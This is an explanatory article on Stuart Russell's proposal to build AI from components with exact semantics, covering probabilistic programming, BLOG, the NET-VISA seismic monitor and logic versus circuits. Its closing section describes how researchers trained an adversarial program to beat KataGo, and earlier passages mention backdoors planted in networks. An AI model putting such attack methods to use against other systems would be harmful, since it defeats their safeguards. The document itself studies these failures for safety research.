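# Well-founded AI: building AI systems from components with understood semantics

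## What the proposal says and the argument behind it

Well-founded AI is a proposal to build AI systems from parts with exact, stated meanings, joined in ways that let engineers work out how the whole system will behave. Designers would be able to write down the rule for what each part represents, and they would establish the safety of the whole from its parts by calculation or proof. The name comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig. The usual method today, used for large language models such as ChatGPT, is end-to-end training, in which developers adjust all of one very large neural network together until its outputs are good, without prescribing what any inner part should represent.

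Russell presents this partly as a return to how AI research used to be done. In his *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he said that for most of the field's history, researchers broke intelligence into parts, worked out each part mathematically and combined them. This made AI resemble aeronautics, electronics or nuclear engineering, and designers could usually tell in advance whether a change would improve a system. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, changed that within about a decade.

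### Networks, probability models and semantics

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and an offset, and applies a simple fixed function f, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each later layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before it. If x is the list of inputs to a layer, W its table of weights and b its list of offsets, the layer computes f(Wx + b). Russell calls the network a circuit because the input runs once through fixed wiring. Training starts from arbitrary weights. A program measures the error on some examples, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. By Russell's figures, the largest networks in 2023 had billions or trillions of adjustable parameters,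 and training them took quintillions of small adjustments.

Anyone who has the network's weights can compute its output by arithmetic, but no rule ties a particular weight, or a number in a middle layer, to a claim about the world such as "there is a pedestrian ahead".

A probability model starts from the claims. It assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and Bayes' rule fixes how those probabilities change when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

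P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. Russell's *Safe AI*, a set of lecture slides from 2023, gives the example of a "Sybil attack", in which one dishonest person opens many accounts that vouch for each other. In his model, when two accounts with the same owner trade, one recommends the other with probability 0.99. Suppose that one trading pair in a hundred shares an owner, and that when the owners differ, one account recommends the other 5 per cent of the time (both numbers are invented for illustration). A single recommendation then raises the probability of a shared owner from 1 per cent to 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0495), or one in six. If the second account also recommends the first, the probability rises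 to about 80 per cent.

Russell writes the model as a probabilistic program, a program with random choices that defines a probability distribution over possible worlds. Two of its lines are `H ~ Beta(20,1)` and `Honest(x) ~ Boolean(H)`. Together they mean that each person is honest with probability H, which is itself uncertain but averages 20/21, or about 95 per cent. Someone who thinks people are less honest than that can find the line and change it, whereas nobody can correct an individual weight in a neural network this way.

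The semantics of a language is the exact rule that fixes what its expressions mean, independently of how anyone computes them. "3 + 4" means seven whether a child counts on her fingers or a chip does the sum. A probabilistic program's meaning is a probability distribution, which is mathematically difficult to define once programs can contain continuous quantities and functions that operate on other functions. In *Semantics for probabilistic programming*, Staton, Yang and colleagues (2016) defined it for an idealised version of the probabilistic language Anglican. They gave the language an operational semantics, which describes the steps of execution, and a denotational semantics, which assigns each program a mathematical object, and proved results relating the two. They then used the semantics to check equations on which certain compiler optimisations and inference algorithms depend. This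 is the kind of rigour Russell asks for, because it gives us reason to trust that these techniques preserve the model's meaning. A semantics is compositional if the meaning of the whole depends only on the meanings of the parts and how they are joined.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has some required property, ideally with a stated bound on the probability of failure. Reaching that confidence by testing alone can take a very large number of trials. A system that fails independently with probability p on each trial will survive n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so testers need about three million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million at 95 per cent confidence. The trials must also resemble the situations the system will meet in use. These requirements are a major reason why builders of dangerous machines analyse the design as well as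 running tests.

### The proposal in Russell's terms

The most complete statement of the proposal is a single slide in *Safe AI*. Well-founded AI builds on a "rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate"; Russell's example is probabilistic programming languages. It derives the properties of the whole agent (a system that perceives and acts) from well-defined components and the structures that combine them. It uses verified software, which someone has proved does what its description requires. It operates in a secure digital ecosystem, where hardware will not run software that lacks a certificate or proof of safety.

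Only the first two clauses concern the design of the intelligence itself, and the Senate testimony's version leaves out the others. The third guards against an ordinary programming error that would spoil a good design. The fourth is needed because a safe design does not stop somebody else from running an unsafe one. For the fourth, Russell looked to proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program arrives with a proof that the receiving machine can check efficiently, though he conceded that it was not yet widely used.

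In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for the Schmidt Sciences fellowship programme that has supported this work since 2022, he defined "well-founded" more broadly than on the slide. There it means that we can understand rigorously how the system works, "what it knows, what it wants, and what it will do", which includes its goals and future conduct. He said the aim was to show that the approach is both powerful and safe, and to draw effort away from the large systems of the big technology firms. The project description in AI2050's *Fellows Community* is more modest and calls the work an "alternative bet" to deep learning, consisting of expressive probabilistic languages, a theory of how to design agents from components, and formal verification.

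Russell (2024) gave the shortest version of the proposal in *AI*, a talk from July 2024. He said that we should build systems "out of elements we understand that are composed in ways we understand", so that we can analyse the whole structure as we analyse a nuclear power plant or an aeroplane. He objected to the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that the system lands from outer space and safety researchers then have to tame it. He wanted people to make safe AI instead, and he even said that if they did the job right, they would not have to do any testing. His own comparison does not support that last claim. Aircraft makers test their designs as well as analysing them, partly because an analysis can rest on a false assumption.

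The proposal leaves room for neural networks. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gave deep learning a "crucial role" in connecting a structured system to raw perceptual data. He also argued that people need not write all of such a system's knowledge by hand, since science is a modular body of well-defined claims that people have ultimately learned from data. The testimony gives AlphaGo as an example of a mixed design. AlphaGo is a traditional game-playing program that searches through possible future moves, using one neural network to choose which branches to explore and another to judge the resulting positions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper on obtaining quantitative safety guarantees, cites a similar advantage of probabilistic programming: one program can combine explicit uncertainty, symbolic code and learned components.

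The 2022 essay also contains a forecast. Russell thought it likely that within a decade the pendulum would swing away from end-to-end deep learning and back toward modular systems with well-defined semantics, built on logic and probability. He acknowledged that many in the field did not share this view. His six reasons were:

- deep learning often generalised badly and needed far more data than a person does;
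- these weaknesses might help to sink flagship projects such as self-driving cars;
- it is an advantage, for rigour, transparency and modularity, to be able to analyse a system as having knowledge and reasoning with it;
- circuits are a limited medium for expressing general knowledge;
- prior knowledge is what lets a learner generalise soundly from a few examples;
- supplying a system with knowledge can improve it where one would otherwise have to supply training data.

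Only the third of the six reasons has much to do with safety. The other five are reasons to expect structured systems to work better, so the forecast rested mainly on their being more capable. Four years later, the strongest general-purpose systems are still large trained networks.

### The argument in five premises

Russell's case is spread over essays, slides, testimony and interviews. Put together, it has five premises:

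1. An AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe needs a high-confidence case for its safety before anyone releases it.
2. Networks trained end to end do not support such a case.
3. Systems made of understood parts, composed in understood ways, do support one.
4. Systems of that kind can be capable enough to take the networks' place.
5. The property that the safety case establishes is the property that matters.

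The first premise comes from the regulation of other dangerous products. Providers of nuclear power, aviation and medicines have to show that the product meets set criteria before selling it, and Russell added that if a provider cannot do so, "so be it". The required confidence rises with the stakes. Sinha, in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, an interview from early 2026, quotes him asking what probability of failure anyone would tolerate, one in a million or one in a trillion, if the alternative is human extinction. With some eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and one in a trillion to less than one. He made the point again in September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, where he compared the requirement to a barrier across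 a racetrack rather than a marshal waving a flag to slow the cars. Some people will resist the requirement because they think extinction so unlikely that ordinary product testing is enough. Others will resist because, although they accept the danger, they expect a less careful rival to win if their own side waits for proof. Russell replies to the second group that any country that loses control of such a system endangers all the others, so all have an interest in a common minimum standard. That supports an agreement but doesn't settle what a country should do until there is one.

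Russell supports the second premise with both our ignorance of how networks work and their known failures. In his testimony, he grants that we can inspect every number in a trained network but says we still don't understand the principles on which it operates. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, can make a standard recognition system misclassify it as almost anything an attacker chooses. Cryptographers have shown how whoever trains a network can plant an undetectable backdoor in it. An amateur rated around 2300 beat a Go program rated around 5200, well above the human champion's 3800 or so, by playing in an unusual but legal style. These cases establish that good average performance is weak evidence about the worst case, but not that no one could ever put a bound on a network's failures. The Go case is also awkward for Russell because the beaten program, like AlphaGo, combines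 learned parts with a well-understood search. The flaw was probably in the learned part, but the search did not correct it.

The main reply to this premise is that networks may become interpretable. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what it computes. If they could fully and accurately describe a network's knowledge and objectives, much of the case for starting again from different parts would disappear. Russell answered in a footnote that the present ignorance "is not for want of trying", with hundreds of papers already written, and he likened the field to neuroscience with better instruments. The outputs AI2050 lists for his own fellowship include a 2024 paper in this field by Jenner, Kapur, Russell and others, which reports evidence that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead. So end-to-end training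 can produce something that resembles a component, and researchers can find it. But finding one mechanism is not enough for assurance, which also requires knowing what the rest of the network does, including on inputs that no one has tried. The second premise is best read as a claim about what anyone can currently demonstrate, and better tools could overturn it.

These two premises give a reason to hold back powerful networks, but not a reason to build well-founded AI. The argument for building it depends on premises 3 to 5.

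Premise 3 needs more than clear definitions. The Sybil program has an exact meaning, but its 0.99 is wrong if real fraudsters' accounts recommend each other 60 per cent of the time. People can use a semantics to derive what follows from a model, but they need evidence to determine whether the model fits the world. The derivations may also become unmanageable when there are thousands of parts and some of them are neural networks. Supporters still see a practical benefit in having parts. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which recommends probabilistic programming languages for modelling human cognition, calls for explicit specifications that people can study, change and validate separately from the rest of the system.

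Premise 4 has the least support. Russell told the senators in 2023 that the field lacked the technical understanding to prescribe a design template with reasonably guaranteed safety properties, like those that exist for standard nuclear plants. In an Estonian interview, ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, he said that programs are much more powerful than circuits, but developers train circuits because a small change to a program usually breaks it, which leaves no smooth path of small improvements for training to follow. He thinks researchers might find languages without that defect, but describes this as an open question. He also doubts that the rival method will succeed. Sinha's *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed*, the second part of the 2026 interview, reports his estimate of a 75 per cent chance that the present effort to build human-level general AI fails for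 technical reasons. Even if that estimate is right, it does not count in favour of probabilistic programs, which could fail too.

The fifth premise concerns the specification, the formal statement of what the system must or must not do. A proof covers only the property in the specification. Russell called "safe" too general a property to define, and proposed that developers instead prove that their systems will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers, or advising terrorists on biological weapons. These are much clearer than "safe", but somebody still has to translate "advising terrorists" into formal terms, and Russell had already told the Senate that such basic requirements are necessary for safety but not sufficient. Understanding an agent's parts also does not give it a good objective. Russell addresses that problem in separate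 work on assistance games, in which the machine has to learn what people want.

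## Probabilistic programs for worlds with unknown objects

In his 2023 slides, Russell traced probabilistic programs from logic in the 1960s, through probability in the 1990s, to probabilistic logics and programs in the 2000s. Each step let researchers express something about the world that they previously couldn't express exactly.

### From logic to probabilistic programs

First-order logic describes a world as a set of objects with properties and relations. Its rules can refer to all objects or to some object, so one rule can cover any number of cases. Logicians define truth in terms of possible worlds, each of which is a complete description of which objects exist, which object each name refers to, and which relations hold. Every sentence is either true or false in a given world, but first-order logic cannot express that one world is more likely than another.

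Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, add the probabilities. The designer lists the variables and draws an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. Each variable also gets a table of probabilities that depends only on its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing to it. In Pearl's well-known example, a burglary (B) or an earthquake (E) can set off a house alarm (A). The probability of a complete world is a product with one factor for each variable:

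P(B, E, A) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E)

As long as its arrows never form a loop, a finite network like this defines exactly one probability distribution. A computer can use it to generate random worlds by choosing each variable's value after its parents' values.

An older approach attaches probabilities directly to logical sentences. A statement such as "at least 90 per cent of burglaries set off the alarm" rules out some distributions but leaves many others, and Russell (2015), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, explains that it is hard to write enough of these statements to leave exactly one. Markov logic avoids this problem by giving each logical formula a weight and using a fixed rule to pick out a single distribution. Domingos and Lowd (2019) present it as a general framework for joining logical and statistical AI, with applications from robotics to computational biology. Russell objects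 that weights trained on a scenario with a given number of objects do not carry over to scenarios with a different number. Adding irrelevant objects can even change an answer by an arbitrary amount.

Russell prefers to extend Bayesian networks, whose weakness is their fixed list of variables. A street of fifty houses needs fifty burglary variables and fifty alarm variables, even though the same rule holds for every house. Several languages of the 1990s let people write the rule once and apply it to every house. *Declarative Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, De Raedt and Kimmig, 2023) traces one branch of this work to Taisuke Sato and David Poole, who added probabilities to logic programs. But in the languages Russell reviews from this stage, somebody still had to supply the list of houses.

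Often nobody has a list of the objects that exist. A radar operator sees blips and has to work out how many aircraft there are. In 2002 the citation index CiteSeer reported more than 120 distinct books by Russell and Norvig, because its software treated differently worded references to the same book as references to different books. Russell illustrates the problem by asking how many children Bill has if William's father is Bill and Junior's father is Bill. A database would return two. In first-order logic the answer is one or more, because William and Junior may be the same person and Bill may have other, unmentioned children. The database makes a closed-universe assumption, under which each name refers to a different object and no other objects exist. An open-universe model drops that assumption and assigns probabilities to worlds that contain different objects.

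### The BLOG language

Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005), in *BLOG*, introduced a language for writing such models. The name is short for Bayesian logic. Its standard teaching example is an urn that holds an unknown number of coloured balls. The short program below adapts one that Wu, Li and colleagues (2016) used in *Swift*, a paper about making BLOG programs run faster:

```
type Ball; type Draw; type Color;
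distinct Color Blue, Green;
distinct Draw D[2];
#Ball ~ UniformInt(1,2);
random Color color(Ball b)
    ~ Categorical({Blue -> 0.5, Green -> 0.5});
random Ball drawn(Draw d)
    ~ UniformChoice({b for Ball b});
obs color(drawn(D[0])) = Blue;
obs color(drawn(D[1])) = Blue;
query size({b for Ball b});
query drawn(D[0]) = drawn(D[1]);
```

The `type` statements declare the kinds of object. The `distinct` statements name two colours and two draws, which exist in every possible world and differ from one another. `#Ball` begins a number statement, which gives a probability distribution for the number of balls, with one and two equally likely. The `random` statements define random functions, whose values vary from world to world. The function `color` assigns a colour to each ball, and `drawn` assigns a ball to each draw, choosing among the existing balls with equal probability. The `obs` statements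 enter the evidence, and the `query` statements specify which posterior probabilities to compute, here for the number of balls and for whether both draws took the same one. Different evidence would require changing only the `obs` statements.

The balls in this program have no names, so the only way to refer to one is with a description such as `drawn(D[0])`, "the ball in the first draw". Two descriptions may describe the same ball.

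A number statement can also make some objects depend on others. Russell's Sybil program contains the statement `#Login(Owner=x) if Honest(x) then = 1 else ~ 10N(2,1)`. An honest person has one login. A dishonest person typically has about a hundred, though ten or a thousand would not be surprising. The origin function `Owner` records the person each login came from. *Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007) uses the same device for radar. At every time step each aircraft may produce a blip, with a probability that depends on its position and velocity, and some blips are false alarms that no aircraft produced. A modeller cannot first settle which objects exist and then fill in their properties, because the number of blips depends on where the aircraft are.

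A possible world in BLOG fixes the value of every number statement and of every random function for every object. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of these values. This product is correct only if exactly one set of values produces each world, so BLOG identifies every object by its type, its origin and a serial number, as in "the third house in the second region".

Russell's 2015 article applies the scheme to a larger version of Pearl's alarm. There are one to three geological regions, each with zero to four houses. Each house may have a burglary, a ringing alarm, both or neither, so it can be in four states. Each region may or may not have an earthquake, so a region and its houses can be in 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 states. Summing over one, two and three regions gives 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 worlds, the number in the article. The program determines the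 probability of every world without anyone having to list them.

### The urn by hand

The urn program has few enough worlds to list by hand. If there is one ball, it is either blue or green, and both draws must take it, so there are two worlds, each with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If there are two balls, there are four ways to colour them and four ways to make the two draws, so there are sixteen worlds, each with probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32. The probabilities of all eighteen worlds add up to 1.

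Now suppose both draws come out blue. This rules out every world in which either draw takes a green ball, and seven worlds remain:

| What the world is like | Worlds | Total probability | Same ball twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball, which is blue | 1 | 8/32 | Yes |
| Two blue balls, with one of them drawn twice | 2 | 2/32 | Yes |
| One blue and one green ball, with the blue one drawn twice | 2 | 2/32 | Yes |
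| Two blue balls, with each drawn once | 2 | 2/32 | No |

The evidence had a total probability of 14/32. Bayes' rule amounts to dividing by that total, so that the surviving worlds again add up to 1:

P(one ball | both blue) = 8/14 = 4/7

P(same ball twice | both blue) = (8 + 2 + 2)/14 = 6/7

The draws raised the first probability, which concerns number (how many balls exist), from 1/2 to 4/7. They raised the second, which concerns identity (whether "the ball in the first draw" and "the ball in the second draw" are one object), from 3/4 to 6/7. Uncertainty about identity would remain even if a reliable witness reported that the urn held two balls. Six of the surviving worlds have two balls, and in four of those the draws took the same one, so the probability of a single object would be 2/3.

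More evidence of the same kind helps surprisingly little. After n blue draws in a row, the probability that there is one ball is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹)

which approaches 2/3 and never passes it. A thousand blue draws would practically eliminate the urn with one green ball, but an urn with two blue balls produces exactly the same draws as an urn with one. A single green draw after a blue one would settle the number immediately. In Milch's version of the problem even that would fail, because his observer misreads the colour one time in five.

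### Programs that leave a trace

A BLOG program describes a world, whereas many other probabilistic languages start from an ordinary program that makes random choices as it runs. They define the program's meaning as a probability distribution over execution traces, where a trace is a record of the choices made in one run. Suppose a program rolls three dice and we learn that they add up to 13. Of the 21 equally likely traces with that total, 12 have an even second die, so the probability that it is even is 12/21. Russell names IBAL, from 2001, as the first significant language of this kind. Church, from 2008, builds on the programming language Scheme and attracted cognitive scientists who wanted to model human learning. Gen, a more recent language from MIT, also works with traces and lets programmers write their own inference procedures to inspect and change them. Because a program can create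 new objects while it runs, these languages can also express open-universe models.

Church differs from BLOG in what happens when the same expression appears twice. In any one BLOG world, a ball has one colour, so `color(b) = color(b)` is always true. In Church, calling a random function twice with the same input makes two separate random choices, and the results may differ. The programmer has to prevent this with `mem`, which stores the first result and reuses it. Without `mem`, a ball could change colour every time the program referred to it, so anyone checking a Church program for errors has to look for places where `mem` is missing.

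Both styles can have an exact semantics, though it has sometimes been defined only after the language was built. Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues observe that the designers of important languages with continuous variables concentrated on inference first. In practice, a particular sampling procedure determined what a program meant, until researchers defined its meaning independently. Staton and colleagues did this for Anglican.

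### When a program has exactly one meaning

Rules that look complete can easily fail to determine the probabilities. Suppose the weather each day is the same as the day before, and there was no first day. Permanent rain and permanent sunshine both satisfy this rule, and so does any mixture of the two, such as a 30 per cent chance of permanent rain and a 70 per cent chance of permanent sunshine.

Wu, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming*, gave a general condition that excludes such cases. Take all the variables in a model and draw an arrow to each one from everything its distribution directly depends on. The resulting graph is well-founded if it contains no infinite chain of ancestors

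v₀ ← v₁ ← v₂ ← …

In other words, every path from a variable back through its parents must reach a variable with no parents after finitely many steps. For a finite graph, this means that there are no loops. The weather example violates this condition because the chain of earlier days never ends. Milch's radar model has infinitely many future time steps but satisfies it, because every chain of aircraft positions stops at time zero.

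The theorem is that a BLOG program whose graph is well-founded represents exactly one probability measure over its variables. A measure assigns probabilities even when there are infinitely many possibilities or continuous quantities. The proof constructs the measure recursively and shows that its parts can be combined in only one way. Milch and colleagues stated a uniqueness result in 2005 for models satisfying certain acyclicity constraints, but the formal results in Milch's thesis covered only discrete variables. Wu and colleagues extended the guarantee to continuous variables, to mixtures of discrete and continuous ones, and to variables with infinitely many parents.

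The mixtures matter because existing software handled them incorrectly. In an example from the same paper, a student is equally likely to be American or Indian. One American student in a hundred has a grade average of exactly 4, the maximum, and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 4. Indian grades follow the same pattern on a scale that goes up to 10. A student with an average of exactly 4 must be American, because the chance that an evenly spread Indian average is exactly 4 is zero. The standard sampling method gives an Indian student a weight of 0.99/10 = 0.099 and an American student a weight of 0.01. It then compares these weights as if they were the same kind of quantity, although 0.099 is a density (a probability per grade point) and 0.01 is a probability, and wrongly concludes that the student is Indian with a probability of about 91 per cent. Wu and colleagues corrected the algorithm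 and proved that its results converge to the right answer, which was possible only because the semantics defines what the right answer is.

No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary BLOG program is well-formed, although Russell notes that simple checks are enough to approve many programs. The theorem's condition is also stricter than it has to be. In another of Milch's examples, a hurricane strikes two cities, and nobody knows which it will reach first. The damage in the first city affects how well the second prepares, and each city's preparations affect its own damage. A graph with an arrow for every possible influence therefore contains a loop from city A to city B and back. But in any particular world the hurricane reaches one city first, so the actual influences don't form a loop and the probabilities are well defined. Even when the theorem guarantees a unique answer, a computer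 may not be able to find it in reasonable time, and the model itself may be inaccurate.

"Well-founded" here is a technical property of a graph, and a far weaker one than what Russell means by "well-founded AI". A language model that generates each word fragment based on the earlier ones also has a well-founded graph and defines a unique probability distribution over texts. BLOG programs differ from the systems Russell wants to replace because their variables stand for things like balls, logins and earthquakes, not because they define a unique distribution.

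### NET-VISA: listening for nuclear tests

The best-known open-universe model in regular use is used to detect earthquakes and explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, and the organisation that monitors compliance, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors. Software at each station registers a detection whenever the signal rises above a threshold, and about 90 per cent of these detections are false alarms. Other software must then infer how many events there were, where and when each one happened, and which detections belong to which event. As in the urn problem, both the number and the identity of the objects are uncertain.

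In a project that began in 2009, Arora, Russell and Sudderth, in *NET-VISA*, recast the task as Bayesian inference. Their model describes how detections come about:

1. A random number of seismic events takes place in a given period, each with a time, location, depth and magnitude. Natural events follow a map learned from historical records. Man-made events are equally likely anywhere on Earth, an assumption that comes from the treaty's rules.
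2. Each event sends out several types of seismic wave. A station either detects a given type or misses it, with a probability that depends on the event's magnitude and depth and on its distance from the station.
3. The arrival time, amplitude and other features of a detection depend on the event and the distance.
4. Each station also produces false detections at its own typical rate.

The program then infers the most probable history of events from the detections. Because it models detection this way, a station's failure to detect an event also counts as evidence. If a station would detect a certain event nine times out of ten (an invented figure), detecting nothing makes the odds of that event ten times lower.

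Russell's 2015 article compares NET-VISA with SEL3, the list of events that the CTBTO's existing software produced automatically, on 27,294 events from 2009 with magnitudes between 3 and 4. SEL3 missed 27.4 per cent of them and NET-VISA missed 11.1 per cent, or roughly 7,500 events against 3,000. A system can miss fewer events by reporting more events overall, so the rate of false reports also matters. *Global seismic monitoring as probabilistic inference*, by Arora, Russell and colleagues, reports that an earlier version of NET-VISA had lower rates of both missed events and false reports than SEL3. When checked against dense regional sensor networks, which pick up many smaller events, NET-VISA found up to 50 per cent more real events than the CTBTO's human analysts had included in their final lists. It also placed North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013 within 0.75 kilometres of the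 tunnel entrance.

These results are impressive, though they come from the system's developers. The developers got the 11.1 per cent figure by running the program on past data and counting the misses, as they would have done with a neural network, rather than by deriving it from the program's semantics. NET-VISA is good evidence that an open-universe model can outperform an established system at a serious task, but it does not demonstrate the kind of assurance by calculation that Russell hopes for.

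In 2015 Russell reported that the CTBTO intended to deploy NET-VISA as soon as possible. By 2021 it had become a "fully-fledged operational software product" (Le Bras, Arora and colleagues, 2021). Analysts at the CTBTO's data centre were using it alongside the older software, as one of their tools for reviewing and improving SEL3, which remained the standard automatic list. The monitoring system as a whole is still provisional. CTBTO (2025) describes the data centre's work as preparation for the treaty's entry into force.

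The problem suited this approach in several ways. Seismologists have studied for a century how waves travel through the Earth, and the developers could put that physics directly into the model. The older software also drew on this research, so the physics alone can't explain the improvement. Much of the improvement probably came from weighing all the evidence together in one probability model. The domain is also narrow. The model deals with little besides events, stations, waves and detections, and its users mostly want to know what happened and where. The developers had years of records from which to estimate the probabilities. Even so, they had to write a special inference algorithm, because the general-purpose ones were too slow.

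NET-VISA also starts from a list of detections that other software has extracted from the raw signals. That extraction discards a great deal of information, according to *SIG-VISA*, a paper on a successor that models the recorded signals directly. The successor could model them because seismologists can describe in some detail what an earthquake looks like on a seismogram. A designer would have no comparable body of physics for modeling how a pedestrian looks to a car's camera, or how a customer's complaint turns into an email.

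## What first-order languages can express that circuits cannot express compactly

NET-VISA's few rules cover any number of earthquakes and stations. Russell thinks neural networks cannot represent general knowledge as concisely, which is one of his reasons for expecting a return to structured systems. He could mean that circuits cannot represent some knowledge at all, that they need far more space for it, or that they are less likely to learn it from data. People often confuse these claims, though they need different evidence.

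For any problem of a fixed size, some circuit can represent the relevant knowledge. A Go board, for example, has finitely many positions, so circuits can compute any function of them, if only by having a separate part for each position. Similarly, the universal approximation theorem shows that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. But the number of units needed could be astronomical, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights, so it doesn't refute the claims about size and learning.

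### The rules of chess at three lengths

In *Unifying Logic and Probability*, Russell compares how many pages the rules of chess would fill in different formal languages. The slides for a talk of the same name, *Unifying Logic and Probability*, show what a typical expression in each would look like:

| Language | Typical expression | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | `On(color,piece,x,y,t)` | 1 |
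| Propositional logic | `WhiteKingOnC4@Move12` | 100,000 |
| State-by-state table | A whole board position, written out square by square | 10³⁸ |

Propositional logic has only complete statements, each true or false, so it cannot generalize over pieces or squares. In chess, with 32 pieces, 64 squares and about 100 moves, it needs 32 × 64 × 100 = 204,800 symbols to record where each piece is at each move, not counting the rules that connect them. The state-by-state table is even longer because it lists every position and the positions that can follow it. Russell classes circuits and ordinary Bayesian networks with propositional logic.

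The comparison covers the rules, which aren't enough to play well. The 100,000 pages would also be very repetitive, so a short program with a few loops could print them. Russell's article describes researchers building large Bayesian networks with such programs, and he complains that nobody treated the programs as something a machine might learn. Convolutional networks, the standard kind for images and board games, also exploit repetition by applying the same small set of weights at every point of the image or board. If we count distinct weights instead of wires, they are much more compact than they appear in the table.

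A classical result in complexity theory is that if a program takes T steps on inputs of a certain length, there is an equivalent circuit for inputs of that length with roughly T × log T gates, which is not much more than the program's running time. The program's text can be far shorter than its running time, because the computer can execute the same lines repeatedly, whereas a circuit needs separate gates for each repetition.

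Russell calls concise models "hence learnable", and learning theory gives him some support. Suppose a learner chooses among N possible rules and finds one that fits every example it has seen. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule has an error rate below ε on new cases if the number of examples is at least

(1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, holds 24,000 bits, so there are at most 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ such pages. For an error rate of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, about 1.7 million examples are enough. For a rulebook of 100,000 pages, the same formula gives about 170 billion. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and large networks often learn from far fewer examples. The learner must also be able to find the short rule, which is difficult when the rules are programs. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the examples.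 Even then, a rule with an error rate of 1 per cent can be wrong every time in a situation that arises once in a thousand games.

### Groups of stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, so judging a position requires knowing which stones are connected. Two rules define this:

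```
same_group(x, x)
same_group(x, z) if same_group(x, y) and adjacent(y, z)
                    and color(y) = color(z)
```

Every stone is in its own group, and so is any same-coloured neighbour of a stone already in the group. The definition of `same_group` is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself. A computer applies the second rule until it finds no more stones, and this works for groups of any shape on boards of any size.

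A circuit can also find groups if its designer knows the size of the board. Each layer has one small unit per point, which switches on if the point holds a stone of the right colour and either that point or a neighbour was on in the previous layer. No path on a 19 by 19 board needs more than 360 steps, so 360 layers of 361 units, about 130,000 units, find the whole group around a given stone. A 25 by 25 board would need about 390,000. Joining short paths into longer ones saves layers, because each round doubles the length covered. Nine rounds are then enough for the 19 by 19 board, though each round takes many more units. None of these circuits is impossibly large, but their designers have to fix the number of layers in advance. A convolutional network can run on a larger board because its weights are shared, but it still has the same number of layers.

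Pure first-order logic has a similar limitation. No single formula about adjacency and colour expresses "these stones are all connected" on boards of every size. Roughly, a formula with a given number of quantifiers (uses of "for all" and "there is") can detect patterns only up to a certain distance. In both a single long ring of stones and two separate rings half as long, every stone has one neighbour on each side. If the rings are long enough, the formula gives the same answer for both arrangements, although only the single ring is connected. A formula that covers paths of up to 360 steps would still fail on a large enough board, just as the circuit would.

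Adding the two rules above as ordinary first-order axioms doesn't solve the problem, because they would also be true if `same_group` held between every pair of stones. A recursive program excludes that possibility by defining `same_group` as the smallest relation that satisfies the rules. Russell's argument is therefore better when he makes it for programs, as he has in recent interviews, than for first-order logic alone. His chess example doesn't show the difference because no rule of chess depends on chains of touching pieces.

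### The attacks on KataGo

The best Go programs also turned out to have a serious weakness in handling connected groups. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, learns by playing against itself and, like AlphaGo, combines search with a neural network. Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Russell based the Go example in his Senate testimony on this work.

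The attacking program could only place stones or pass. In training, it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves, but had no access to the network's weights. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it began to win. The first successful strategy got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind on points, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attack then lost all 1,000 test games.

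They repeated the training against the repaired program and got a different strategy, in which KataGo builds a large ring of stones and the attacker captures it. With 4,096 visits per move (roughly the number of positions it examines), KataGo plays far above human level, but it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to the attacker. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo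 bot, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

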